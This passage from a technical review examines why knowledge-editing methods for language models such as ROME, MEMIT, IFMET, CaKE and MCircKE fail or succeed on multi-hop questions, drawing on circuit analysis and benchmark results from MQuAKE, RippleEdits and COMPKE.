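The standard test comes from *MQuAKE* (2023). Each case chains two to four facts, called hops, into one question and changes at least one of them. For example, if an edit changes the author of *Paradiso* from Dante Alighieri to Mark Twain, the model should complete "The author of Paradiso is a citizen of" with "the United States" instead of "Italy".

*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes the two datasets that researchers use most. One has 1,000 two-hop cases, 1,000 three-hop cases and 1,000 four-hop cases. The other, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on changes over time, each with one edit and most with two hops. Every case in both datasets has three wordings of its question.

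RippleEdits, from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), tests the other facts that should change when one fact does. Besides the relation specificity score discussed earlier, it includes two kinds of two-hop question. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. In Compositionality I (CI), the edited fact is the first hop, as in a question about the profession of Prince's sibling. In Compositionality II (CII), it is the second hop, as in a question about who the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has as a sibling.

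On MQuAKE-T, GPT-J recalled the edited facts almost perfectly with every editing method tested except fine-tuning, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell far below that of the unedited model. Accuracy fell further when the model received more edits at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to write out each step, raised accuracy substantially.

### Shared components, different connections

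If a model answered a two-hop question with the same circuits it uses for each hop alone, an edit that works on one hop should also work in the two-hop question. Yao and colleagues measured how much of each one-hop circuit reappears in the two-hop circuit, using facts for which the unedited model answered all the questions correctly.

| One-hop circuit | Nodes that reappear | Edges that reappear |
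|---|---|---|
| First hop | 83.3% | 63.2% |
| Second hop | 70.3% | 45.3% |
| Both relations merged into one | 71.4% | 49.4% |

The last row covers questions that the model can treat as a single relation. For example, it can treat the language of a person's hometown as their "mother tongue".

The two-hop circuit contains most of the second-hop circuit's components, including mover heads, but fewer than half of that circuit's connections. This is consistent with the model looking up the second fact by a different route when the question doesn't name that fact's subject.

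However, these percentages need a baseline. If a two-hop circuit contained 70% of the model's nodes, it would also contain about 70% of any randomly chosen set of nodes. Measuring overlap with the circuit for an unrelated fact would show how much of the 83% and 70% is specific to these questions. Because these graphs don't separate token positions, two circuits can also share an MLP even if it acts at the subject in one and at the final token in the other.

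### When the new object becomes the answer

Yao and colleagues also edited the home country of the French fashion designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. They then asked for the official currency and the capital of his home country. The unedited model had answered both questions correctly, but the edited model answered "China" to both.

In the unedited model, a mover head in the two-hop circuit extracted the answer to the second hop. After the edit, it extracted "China" instead. Yao and colleagues conclude that the edited information saturates the circuit. The edited model still uses part of the original circuit, including the mover head, but the relation in the question no longer determines even the type of answer the model gives, as the override hypothesis predicts.

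The wrong answer doesn't show whether the second step failed. Suppose the later layers correctly recall China's currency and add 7 to the score of "yuan", while the mover head adds 9 to the score of "China". The model answers "China" even though the second step worked. Comparing the scores of "yuan" and "euro" below the top answer would show whether the edit had reached the second step.

The Mugler edit is a single case, but Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) report similar behavior in *COMPKE*, using a benchmark of 11,924 complex questions. When they examined individual answers, they found that edited models often answered any related question by repeating the new information.

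Repeating the edited fact can even raise a model's score. One COMPKE edit adds San Francisco and New York to the places where the film *Christine* was shot. The question is where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed, and the edit adds San Francisco to the correct answer. A model that simply lists the new locations gets credit for San Francisco. Cheng and colleagues think such repetition largely explains why MEMIT scored 22.4 in Qwen2.5-3B, while MeLLo, which stores edits outside the model, scored 3.8.

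Llama-3.1-8B showed a different pattern. After single MEMIT edits, it scored only 4.9 for adding new entities to its answers and 33.2 for keeping the ones that should remain, so repeating the new object can't be the main failure in every model.

### Correct answers without the first hop

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model recalled both facts. Yao and colleagues removed the first relation from such questions, leaving only the subject and the second relation. For Mugler, this would leave something like "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is". GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA could still answer the original question correctly. The effect was much weaker in an aligned model, one trained further to behave as its developers intend.

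Chughtai and colleagues' additive account explains how this can happen. Mugler's name and the word "currency" each raise the euro's score, so the model doesn't need to work out his home country as a separate step.

Such a shortcut can make an edit appear to fail. If the model's association between Mugler and the euro doesn't depend on the stored fact about his home country, changing that fact to China may leave the association intact, and the model will still answer "euro". The model wasn't using the circuit for two-step recall before the edit, so a failure of that circuit can't explain why the answer stayed the same. The test can also wrongly count an edit as successful two-step recall, since an edit that makes Mugler's vector resemble those of people connected with China could raise the score of "yuan" directly.

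*PokeMQA* (2023) proposes a stricter score, hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is also correct. This works only when the model writes out its steps. When it answers directly, researchers have to remove shortcuts from the test set before they edit the model.

### Running out of layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied when each hop of a two-hop query takes place. They built 82,020 queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The intermediate answer, John Lennon, is the bridge entity, and the final answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six unedited models, they removed the queries that the model still answered correctly without the source entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), which were about 10–14% of the total.

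They propose that recall takes place in three stages:

1. In the early layers, the vector at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the final token.
3. In the later layers, the model uses it at the final token to find Yoko Ono.

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to see which entity a vector represents. This technique copies the vector into another prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity, then checks the text the model generates. They compared queries the model answered correctly with queries where it knew both facts separately but couldn't combine them.

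They also tested whether failures occur because the second lookup starts too late. Their method, back-patching, copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reruns the model from there, which gives the vector a second pass through some of the layers.

Each pair of layer numbers in the table gives the mean layer at which the entity first appeared, for solved and then for failed queries. The last column gives the share of failures that back-patching corrected at "Imagine" and at the final token.

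| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Final answer at final token | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 66% / 56% |
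| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 63% / 62% |

The bridge entity appeared before the final answer in every model, which supports the proposed order. The evidence that failures start with a late first hop is weaker, because the bridge entity appeared later in failed queries in only four of the six models, and in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was just 0.2 layers. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 41–78% of cases, so the models may process the remaining queries differently.

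The back-patching results are upper limits because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any combination of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such combinations, and some could succeed just by disturbing a model that was already close to the right answer. Trying the same number of random changes of similar size would show how often this happens.

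An edit's effect on a two-step question depends on which step uses the edited fact. If the first step uses it, the question names the edited subject, and later layers can use the new object to look up the second fact. If the second step uses it, the model may identify the subject only after the early layers that MEMIT edits, and at a token whose key doesn't resemble the edit's key. Later components that still support the old fact can then produce the old answer.

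### The same edit in first and second place

Zhang and colleagues found a similar order in unedited GPT-J, which has 28 layers. In logit-lens readings at the final token, the bridge entity peaked in layers 15–17 and the final answer in layers 21–24. When the question named the subject directly, the subject's name did not peak in this way before the answer. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each curve to range from 0 to 1, so the curves show when the information appears but not how strong it is.

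Lowering the scores of the bridge entity's tokens in the final token's vector at layers 17–19 reduced the probability of the final answer, while lowering the score of an unrelated token had no significant effect. The bridge entity therefore seems to help produce the answer.

Another, less convincing test is meant to show that deeper MLPs perform the second lookup. As Zhang and colleagues define it, the test removes the bridge entity from an MLP's output and measures the answer's probability in that same output. That probability could drop simply because related words such as "Spain" and "Madrid" have similar output vectors. To show that the MLP uses "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid", researchers would have to change the MLP's input and measure its output.

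The clearest evidence that the position of the edited fact matters comes from edits with PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT. Zhang and colleagues edited layers 3–8 of GPT-J and tested about 300 two-hop questions for each position. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the unedited model gave the old answer and the percentage on which the edited model gave the new one.

| Prompt and model | Edited fact is first hop | Edited fact is second hop |
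|---|---|---|
| Question, unedited | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Question, PMET | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| Sentence to complete, unedited | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Sentence to complete, PMET | 43.4 | 4.6 |

The edit works in many questions when the edited fact is used in the first step of recall, and in almost none when it is used in the second. In the first case, the edited model does better than the unedited one. Some of the new answers may be easier to guess, such as "United States" for an author's nationality, so 64.3% probably overstates how often the model combines the facts properly.

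RippleEdits scores differ in the same direction. Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits, 73 with CI questions and 73 with CII questions. Some edits had both.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: CI | GPT-2 XL: CII | LLaMA2-7B: CI | LLaMA2-7B: CII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| In-context editing | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| MEGA | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

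ROME and MEMIT almost never succeed when the edited fact is needed for the second step of recall. But in-context editing, which changes no weights, does no better. Unedited early layers can't fully explain its failure, so these models may be poor at such questions.

MEGA, which steers activations in later layers, does much better on CII. This fits the timing account, but it doesn't show that MEGA improves two-step recall. In CII, the new object is the correct final answer, so a method that pushes the model toward that object can succeed without using the first hop.

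### Editing deeper layers as well

Zhang and colleagues propose IFMET, which adds a second edit where they think the second lookup happens. The first edit is an ordinary PMET edit to layers 3–8 of GPT-J at the last subject token. The second changes layers 16–20 at the final token and uses a two-hop prompt. For the Hartford edit, the prompt could be "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The extra fact, that Barcelona is in Spain, comes from Wikidata or from the model itself.

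Across 3,000 MQuAKE cases, IFMET raised the share of correct new answers from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0%. With chain-of-thought prompting, the share rose from 17.0% to 31.0%. To find out which changes mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time on a smaller set of cases. Edit success and specificity mean the same here as on CounterFact.

| Method | Multi-hop accuracy | Edit success | Specificity |
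|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 | 69.9 |
| Without the first edit | 23.1 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| Second edit with a one-hop prompt | 17.7 | 100.0 | 77.7 |
| Second edit in shallow layers | 15.1 | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| Second edit not at the final token | 18.1 | 88.2 | 78.6 |

The gain depends on combining a two-hop prompt, deeper layers and the final token. This supports the timing account, as does a similar result in LLaMA2-7B, where multi-hop accuracy rose from 16.4% to 28.4%. The combination also lowers specificity, by almost nine points in GPT-J and about eight in LLaMA2-7B.

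Part of the improvement may come from training and test questions being similar, because the two-hop prompts for the second edit use the same types of relation as MQuAKE. Testing on relations absent from those prompts would show whether the edit makes the fact available for new questions or mainly teaches the model to answer questions of a familiar form.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the edits were near the start, middle or end of the chain, and these results also suggest a limit. The table shows the results without chain-of-thought prompting, with the share of new answers first and the share of old answers second.

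| Model | Start (1,824 cases) | Middle (390) | End (786) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 6.0 / 38.4 | 16.9 / 35.9 | 7.0 / 44.3 |
| PMET | 12.1 / 23.6 | 16.1 / 35.7 | 6.5 / 41.9 |
| IFMET | 20.2 / 20.2 | 15.3 / 34.3 | 33.4 / 24.3 |

IFMET helps most when the edited fact comes last, so that the new object is the final answer. It does not help when the edited fact is in the middle and the model has to use the new object to recall another fact. Writing the new object at the final token in layers 16–20 may produce it as an answer but leave too few layers for another lookup. Two later methods, CaKE and MCircKE, aim edits at the circuits needed for multi-step recall.

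For facts at the end of the chain, chain-of-thought prompting raised PMET's share of new answers only from 6.5% to 11.9%, and the share of old answers hardly changed, from 41.9% to 43.2%. Late lookup therefore does not explain all of the failures, because chain-of-thought prompting should avoid the timing problem by having the model write down the name of the bridge entity and then process it from the early layers onward. GPT-J may not have followed the steps reliably, or the worked examples in the prompt may have weakened the edit.

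### Two failures with different wrong answers

In the Mugler case, the edit takes effect, but the model gives the edit's new object instead of the answer to the next step. In the Picasso case, the edit has too little effect, and the model retrieves the old fact in later layers. The two failures should lead to different answers, but for some questions, the answer doesn't show whether one of these failures occurred, the edit succeeded, or the model used a shortcut.

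| Edit and question | Correct answer | New object dominates | Old fact retrieved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugler's home country becomes China: what is its capital? | Beijing | China | Not expected, because the question names Mugler |
| Spain's capital becomes Hartford: what is the capital of the country where Barcelona is? | Hartford | Hartford | Madrid |
| Same edit: who is the mayor of that capital? | Hartford's mayor | Hartford | Madrid's mayor |

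If the edited model answers "Paris" to the first question, the cause is more likely a shortcut from Mugler to Paris than late retrieval of his home country. A correct answer to the second question could come from a new object that dominates regardless of the question. The answer to the third question is different in each column because the edited fact is in the middle of the chain.

PMET's scores suggest that both failures may occur. When the edits were toward the end of the chain, the share of old answers barely fell and that of new answers didn't rise, as expected if the model retrieves the old fact late. When the edits were toward the start, old answers fell by 14.8 percentage points but new answers rose by only 6.1. The share that were neither old nor new rose from 55.5% to 64.3%. Some of these may repeat the new object, but the scores don't separate them from other errors.

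*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J in more detail, with 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. It scores the edited hop, the unedited hop and the full question separately, which can show whether an edit has damaged the other fact the question needs. Recording whether each wrong answer is the new object, the old final answer or something else would also show how common each failure is.

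## Edits aimed at the discovered circuit

IFMET improved two-step recall by adding a second edit in deeper layers. If edited facts fail to carry over to indirect questions because ROME and MEMIT leave the rest of the circuit unchanged, changing more of the circuit should help. Two later methods try this. CaKE trains the model on tasks designed around the circuit for two-step recall, and MCircKE trains only the weights in a circuit extracted for each case.

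### Where tracing finds a fact and where edits work

An early test gave reason to doubt that locating a fact helps to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one through the model's MLPs. They also made ROME edits at nine layers. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

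ROME and MEMIT can edit GPT-J successfully in layers 4–9, but tracing located many facts in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easily ROME succeeds. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for tracing results to explain. The figures still weaken the original reason for choosing which layer to edit, because ROME can insert an answer at almost any layer, whether or not tracing finds the old fact there. This is what one would expect if ROME adds a new signal instead of replacing a stored one.

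Hase and colleagues found a closer relationship between tracing results and editing success when they made the editing task resemble causal tracing, by adding noise to the subject and editing the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. They also point out that a successful edit at a located component does not show that the location mattered, because an edit elsewhere might have worked as well. The same objection applies to edits aimed at circuits.

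In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) found circuits harder to edit than the rest of the model. They trained a mask to find the half of GPT-2's parameters that best preserved its behavior on a classification task. They then fine-tuned either that half or the other half on 198 false statements, such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog". Before editing, the circuit gave the true answers higher probabilities. After editing, the median probability of the new answer was about 0.04% in the circuit and 99% in the other half. Random halves showed no such difference, and fine-tuning the full model worked best.

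Ge and colleagues set every parameter outside the edited half to zero, so each half had to work alone. The experiment does not show that a circuit resists editing when the rest of the model is intact. A half selected for reproducing the model's old behavior may also need more training before it gives new answers.

Both studies tested direct statements of the edited fact. The edit's location could matter more for indirect questions, where the model may use the fact at a different layer.

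### Two ways to lose the intermediate answer

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) first studied how unedited models fail at two-step recall and then designed their editing method. Their account follows the three stages that Biran and colleagues proposed, but adds that the middle layers bring the second relation to the final token along with the bridge entity.

To test this account, Yao and colleagues replaced either the entity or the relation at the final token. If a prompt asks for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, replacing France with China should change the answer to "renminbi", while replacing "official currency" with "capital" should change it to "Paris". Replacing the entity worked in 85.4% of cases in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the relation worked in only about 56% and 55%, so there is weaker evidence that the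 final token holds the relation in a usable form.

They then compared questions the model solved with two kinds it failed despite knowing each fact separately. In the first kind, the model could still combine the same bridge entity and second relation when the question began with a different first fact. In the second, it failed with every first fact. The table shows how often Patchscopes detected each piece of information at the final token, with the mean layer of first detection in brackets.

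| Model and information | Solved | Failed, but solved with another first fact | Failed with every first fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, bridge entity | 67.8% (13.2) | 59.8% (9.8) | 17.7% (21.1) |
| LLaMA3-8B, final answer | 56.5% (18.8) | 22.7% (20.7) | 18.3% (18.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bridge entity | 52.9% (7.9) | 63.7% (9.5) | 18.9% (13.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, final answer | 71.2% (16.4) | 39.4% (17.4) | 25.2% (11.4) |

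When the model failed with every first fact, the bridge entity rarely reached the final token, which Yao and colleagues call a propagation failure. In the other failures, the bridge entity usually reached the final token but did not lead to the answer, which they attribute to a weak signal. Interventions gave some support to this distinction. Copying the bridge entity directly to the final token usually helped more with propagation failures, while back-patching, which runs a vector through some layers a second time, helped more with weak signals.

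The evidence for weak signals is indirect, because Patchscopes tests whether a vector can be decoded as an entity, not how strongly the vector represents it. In Qwen2.5, the bridge entity was detectable more often in this group of failures than in the solved questions.

### Why the edited layer matters for indirect questions

Yao and colleagues describe an edited MLP as the original layer plus a term that switches on only for certain inputs:

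MLP(x) = Wx + G(x)·δ(x)

Here δ(x) is the change the edit makes, and G(x) is 1 if x resembles the edited entity's representation and 0 otherwise. The binary G(x) simplifies ROME, whose effect varies with the similarity between keys, but it still captures the timing problem. If the model identifies the entity only after the edited layer, G(x) stays at 0.

An edit in a late layer should have the opposite weakness. WISE, for example, adds a second version of a late MLP's weights and uses it for inputs related to an edit. If the edited fact comes first in the chain, the model may already have used the old fact before it reaches that layer. The percentages of two-hop questions answered correctly support this prediction:

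| Method | LLaMA3-8B: edited fact first | LLaMA3-8B: edited fact second | Qwen2.5-7B: edited fact first | Qwen2.5-7B: edited fact second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layer) | 16.7 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| WISE (late layer) | 49.9 | 67.4 | 8.3 | 33.6 |

The early edit does better when the edited fact comes first, and the late edit does better when it comes second. The two methods differ in more than their layer, so comparisons within each row are more informative than comparisons between them. ROME scores low even when the edited fact comes first, so editing an early enough layer is not sufficient for a high score.

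Yao and colleagues also tracked the answer's rank across layers before and after edits that changed a model's answer for Japan's official language from Japanese to Korean. In the unedited model, the answer rose gradually through the middle and later layers. After a MEMIT edit, it also rose gradually, but earlier. After a WISE edit, it jumped at layer 29. The MEMIT result is what one would expect if the unchanged later layers process the altered subject vector much as usual. However, the example covers only one fact, and ranks do not show whether the new answer's signal was unusually strong. The prompt also names Japan, so the example does not show what would happen with an indirect question.

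### Training the model to use the new fact

CaKE addresses these failures through its training data. For an edit that changes a person's citizenship from Switzerland to Japan, Yao and colleagues create three kinds of text:

- Plain statements and paraphrases of the new fact.
- Tasks in which the model has to identify the person before it can use the new fact. One prompt describes several people by the color of their clothes and then asks for the citizenship of the person in green.
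- Tasks in which the model has to use the new fact to find something else. One prompt says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page shows the person's country of citizenship.

The second kind requires the model to use the fact late in the computation, and the third requires it to keep working with the new object after recalling it. Clothes and page numbers are temporary details, so the tasks do not reveal facts the model will need in the test.

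They then fine-tune the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains a small addition to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the addition has rank at most r. CaKE uses r = 8 and adds these updates to MLPs throughout the model. It does not extract a circuit for the fact or limit training to one. Like ROME and MEMIT, it leaves the attention heads' weights unchanged.

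The table compares accuracy on the individual facts in each chain with accuracy on the multi-hop questions, for MQuAKE's counterfactual cases and for MQuAKE-T.

| Model and method | Counterfactual: individual facts | Counterfactual: multi-hop | MQuAKE-T: individual facts | MQuAKE-T: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 89.5 | 8.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
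| LLaMA3-8B, IFMET | 81.9 | 23.2 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B, LoRA on the plain facts | 66.0 | 27.6 | 92.3 | 66.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 91.5 | 81.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B, LoRA on the plain facts | 93.1 | 53.2 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| LLaMA3-70B, CaKE | 93.5 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 94.6 |

CaKE scored 57.1% with the 8B model and 63.3% with the 70B model on a revised version of the counterfactual set. The 8B model recalls the individual facts almost as well when edited with ROME as with CaKE, but with ROME it rarely combines them correctly, so multi-hop accuracy depends on more than whether the model has stored the new fact.

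On the counterfactual set, CaKE beats plain LoRA by 29.7 percentage points in the 8B model but by 12.2 in the 70B model. On MQuAKE-T, its lead in the 70B model is only 4 points. Larger models seem better at using a fact they have learned from plain statements, so they gain less from practice using it.

CaKE improves two-step recall without changing any attention weights. The later MLPs might have learned to use the fact, or the earlier ones might have produced vectors that the existing heads handle better. Training only the early layers on the same data would show whether the later MLPs need to change. CaKE's training data is also larger and more varied, as well as better matched to the circuit, so another useful test would replace the special tasks with an equal number of prompts that restate the fact.

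In one example, Yao and colleagues edited a model to change the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, then asked for the capital of his country. The model answered "London" after CaKE, "Moscow" after MEMIT, and "Birmingham" after AlphaEdit, a related method that limits interference with stored facts. At the final token, both the bridge entity and the second relation had higher logits after CaKE than after the other two edits. The MEMIT answer was still a capital, so the relation had influenced it even though the model had not found the right country.

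CaKE changed LLaMA3-8B's scores on four general benchmarks by less than one point each. But these benchmarks test common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, so they would not show whether the new object also appears in answers to other questions about the edited subject.

### Limiting training to a circuit

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, test the role of the circuit more directly with MCircKE. For each case, the method has four steps:

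1. Join the original facts into one multi-hop prompt, such as one asking for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen.
2. Write a corrupted prompt with the same structure but another person, such as Lionel Messi.
3. Score all the edges with EAP-IG and keep those with the largest absolute scores (4,000 in GPT-2 Large).
4. Train LoRA updates of rank 32 in the attention and MLP matrices that belong to the circuit, and freeze the rest.

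In its standard form, MCircKE trains only on the statement of the edited fact. It uses the multi-hop prompt to choose which weights to train. Because it ranks edges by absolute score, it also keeps edges that suppress the answer, whereas the search in the 2024 knowledge-circuit study deleted them.

Before testing the method, Zhao and colleagues looked for components that take part in two-step recall but not in one-step recall. They compared the circuit for recalling the language of *Crysis 2*'s developer with the circuit for recalling the language of Crytek, the developer. The additional components in the two-step circuit were mostly in the middle and late layers. This fits the timing account, but the comparison covers only one pair of prompts.

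They also classified heads by how much each one restored an answer when they copied its output from a clean run into a corrupted one. The effect of head c is

IE(c) = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

where m is the difference between the logits of the clean and corrupted answers. If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −4 and copying one head raises the corrupted score to −2, that head's effect is 2/8 = 0.25.

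Of the 720 heads in GPT-2 Large, 54 had an average effect of at least 0.01 on one of the two answers. Fourteen mainly affected the bridge entity, nine mainly affected the final answer and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the answer heads, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016).

Zhao and colleagues measured heads' effects on the bridge entity using the first question alone, and their effects on the final answer using the complete two-hop question. A "bridge head" therefore helps answer a direct question about the bridge entity, but it may do something else when the model has to use that entity to find another fact. The two groups of heads also overlap heavily, which makes it hard to treat them as separate stages.

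The next table gives multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.0 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 |
| LoRA on the full model | 24.1 | 25.6 | 9.8 | 31.2 |
| CaKE | 35.0 | 40.5 | 56.3 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 46.2 |

MCircKE has the highest score in all four models, but its lead over CaKE falls from 15.5 points in GPT-2 Large to 2.9 in GPT-J. In GPT-2 Large, most of the lead comes from two-hop questions (67.9% against 37.0%), and the two methods are almost equal on four-hop questions (41.5% against 40.4%). GPT-2 Large recalled the edited fact itself more often after CaKE edits (71.7%) than after MCircKE edits (64.9%).

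The Qwen results show that such comparisons depend heavily on the setup. On the revised counterfactual set, Yao and colleagues reported 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues reported 35.4% for CaKE and 39.0% for ROME with Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in the model version, prompts or scoring could explain the gap between the two papers, which is larger than MCircKE's lead over either method.

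### The circuit, the size of the update or the choice of chain

MCircKE changes far more weights than ROME, so its advantage over ROME does not show that the circuit matters. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence by varying which part of GPT-2 Large they trained, in a test on 1,000 cases.

| Part trained | Edited fact | Multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| All MLPs | 58.9 | 26.0 |
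| Random edges, as many as in the circuit | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| Extracted circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |

Training the full model changes the most weights but gives much lower accuracy than training the circuit, so the size of the update cannot explain the gain. The MLP result suggests that changing attention weights helps when the training text contains only the edited fact, although CaKE shows that suitable training data can make doing so unnecessary.

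The random control is harder to interpret because an edge has no weights of its own, so training an edge means training the matrices at its ends. GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 edges, by the same count that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small, and each head is at one end of more than 2,100 of them. A uniform random sample of 4,000 edges would include about ten for each head and at least a few for most MLPs.

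Training the matrices at the ends of those edges would change most of the model. The results should therefore resemble those of full-model training, but accuracy was much lower on both the edited fact and the multi-hop questions. The random control may have sampled edges or selected matrices differently, but Zhao and colleagues do not explain how. A clearer control would train randomly chosen matrices, with the same number of query, key, value, output and MLP matrices in each layer as in the circuit.

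Experiments that vary the circuit's size are also inconclusive. With only 100–300 edges, accuracy on the edited fact was still about 62%, but accuracy on four-hop questions fell to about 25%. Performance leveled off above 2,000 edges. A larger circuit may include more of the components that two-step recall needs, but it also gives training more matrices to change, so either could explain the better results.

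MCircKE may also benefit from information about the chain used in the test. Its circuit search uses the original facts that connect the edited fact to the test question, whereas ROME uses only the edited fact and CaKE's tasks use invented clothes and page numbers. MCircKE is not given the new final answer, but it can select components that already respond to the relevant second relation. In normal use, developers would not know which chain a later question will follow.

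Researchers could measure this advantage by extracting the circuit from the edited fact alone, or from a different chain that contains it, and leaving the training unchanged. None of the published controls does this. If accuracy remained at 67.7%, the particular chain would not matter.

Many of the selected components may not be specific to one chain. Across 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large, Zhao and colleagues found that pairs of circuits overlapped much more than random sets of the same sizes. They suggest reusing circuits to save computation. Using one shared circuit for every edit would also test whether MCircKE needs a circuit specific to each case or only a good general choice of weights for factual recall.

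Training MCircKE on CaKE's tasks as well makes the two methods' training data more similar. In this comparison, MCircKE scored 47.3% in GPT-2 Large and CaKE scored 35.0%. This suggests that MCircKE's choice of weights helps, although MCircKE also trains attention matrices. The added tasks raised its accuracy on four-hop questions from 41.5% to 49.3% but lowered it on two-hop questions from 67.9% to 54.1%, so the benefits of the two approaches are not additive.

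It is also unclear whether MCircKE always produces real two-step recall. With MCircKE, GPT-2 Large answered 98.9% of MQuAKE-T questions correctly, compared with 40.3% with CaKE. The 98.9% is surprisingly high for a model with 774 million parameters. Repeating the edit's new object could have inflated it, because that object is the correct answer whenever the edited fact comes last in the chain. The same repetition may have raised some COMPKE scores.

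For edits to the first fact, the new bridge entity's median logit-lens rank at the last layer improved from 1,072 to 34. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the new fact enters the reasoning process, but the rank would also improve if the edited model had a strong tendency to repeat the new object. They tested for side effects on two general benchmarks, where scores changed little, but not on other questions about the edited subject.

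### Editing transcoder features at the subject

Circuit-based selection can also make an edit more precise. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use transcoder features to choose a much smaller target than an MLP matrix. They build an attribution graph for the old answer, remove weak connections and select the remaining features that are active at the last subject token. Then they train new output vectors for these features to make the model produce the new object. During use, SCAN adds the difference between the new and old outputs to the model's activations:

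Δh = Σᵤ zᵤ(f̂ᵤ − fᵤ)

Here zᵤ is the activation of feature u, and fᵤ and f̂ᵤ are its original and edited output vectors. The model's own weights stay unchanged. SCAN builds a graph for each new prompt and applies the edit only if the selected features overlap enough with those stored for the edited fact.

After 1,000 successive CounterFact edits, SCAN scored much higher than AlphaEdit:

| Model and method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Specificity |
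|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, AlphaEdit | 55.4 | 18.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemma2-2B, SCAN | 100.0 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlphaEdit | 91.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SCAN | 100.0 | 98.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, SCAN | 100.0 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

Much of this advantage may come from storing edits separately, so that later edits do not keep changing the same weights, and from deciding when to apply them. Applying the same rule to randomly chosen features at the subject would show how much the graph contributes.

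Liu and colleagues tested which features identify an edited fact. When they selected features from the whole graph in Qwen3-8B, an edit prompt's features overlapped slightly less with those of its paraphrases (0.26) than with those of prompts about other subjects (0.30). When they used only features at the last subject token, the overlap was 0.59 with paraphrases and 0.16 with prompts about other subjects. Many features at the final token represent general categories such as languages, so they don't reliably indicate which fact a prompt concerns.

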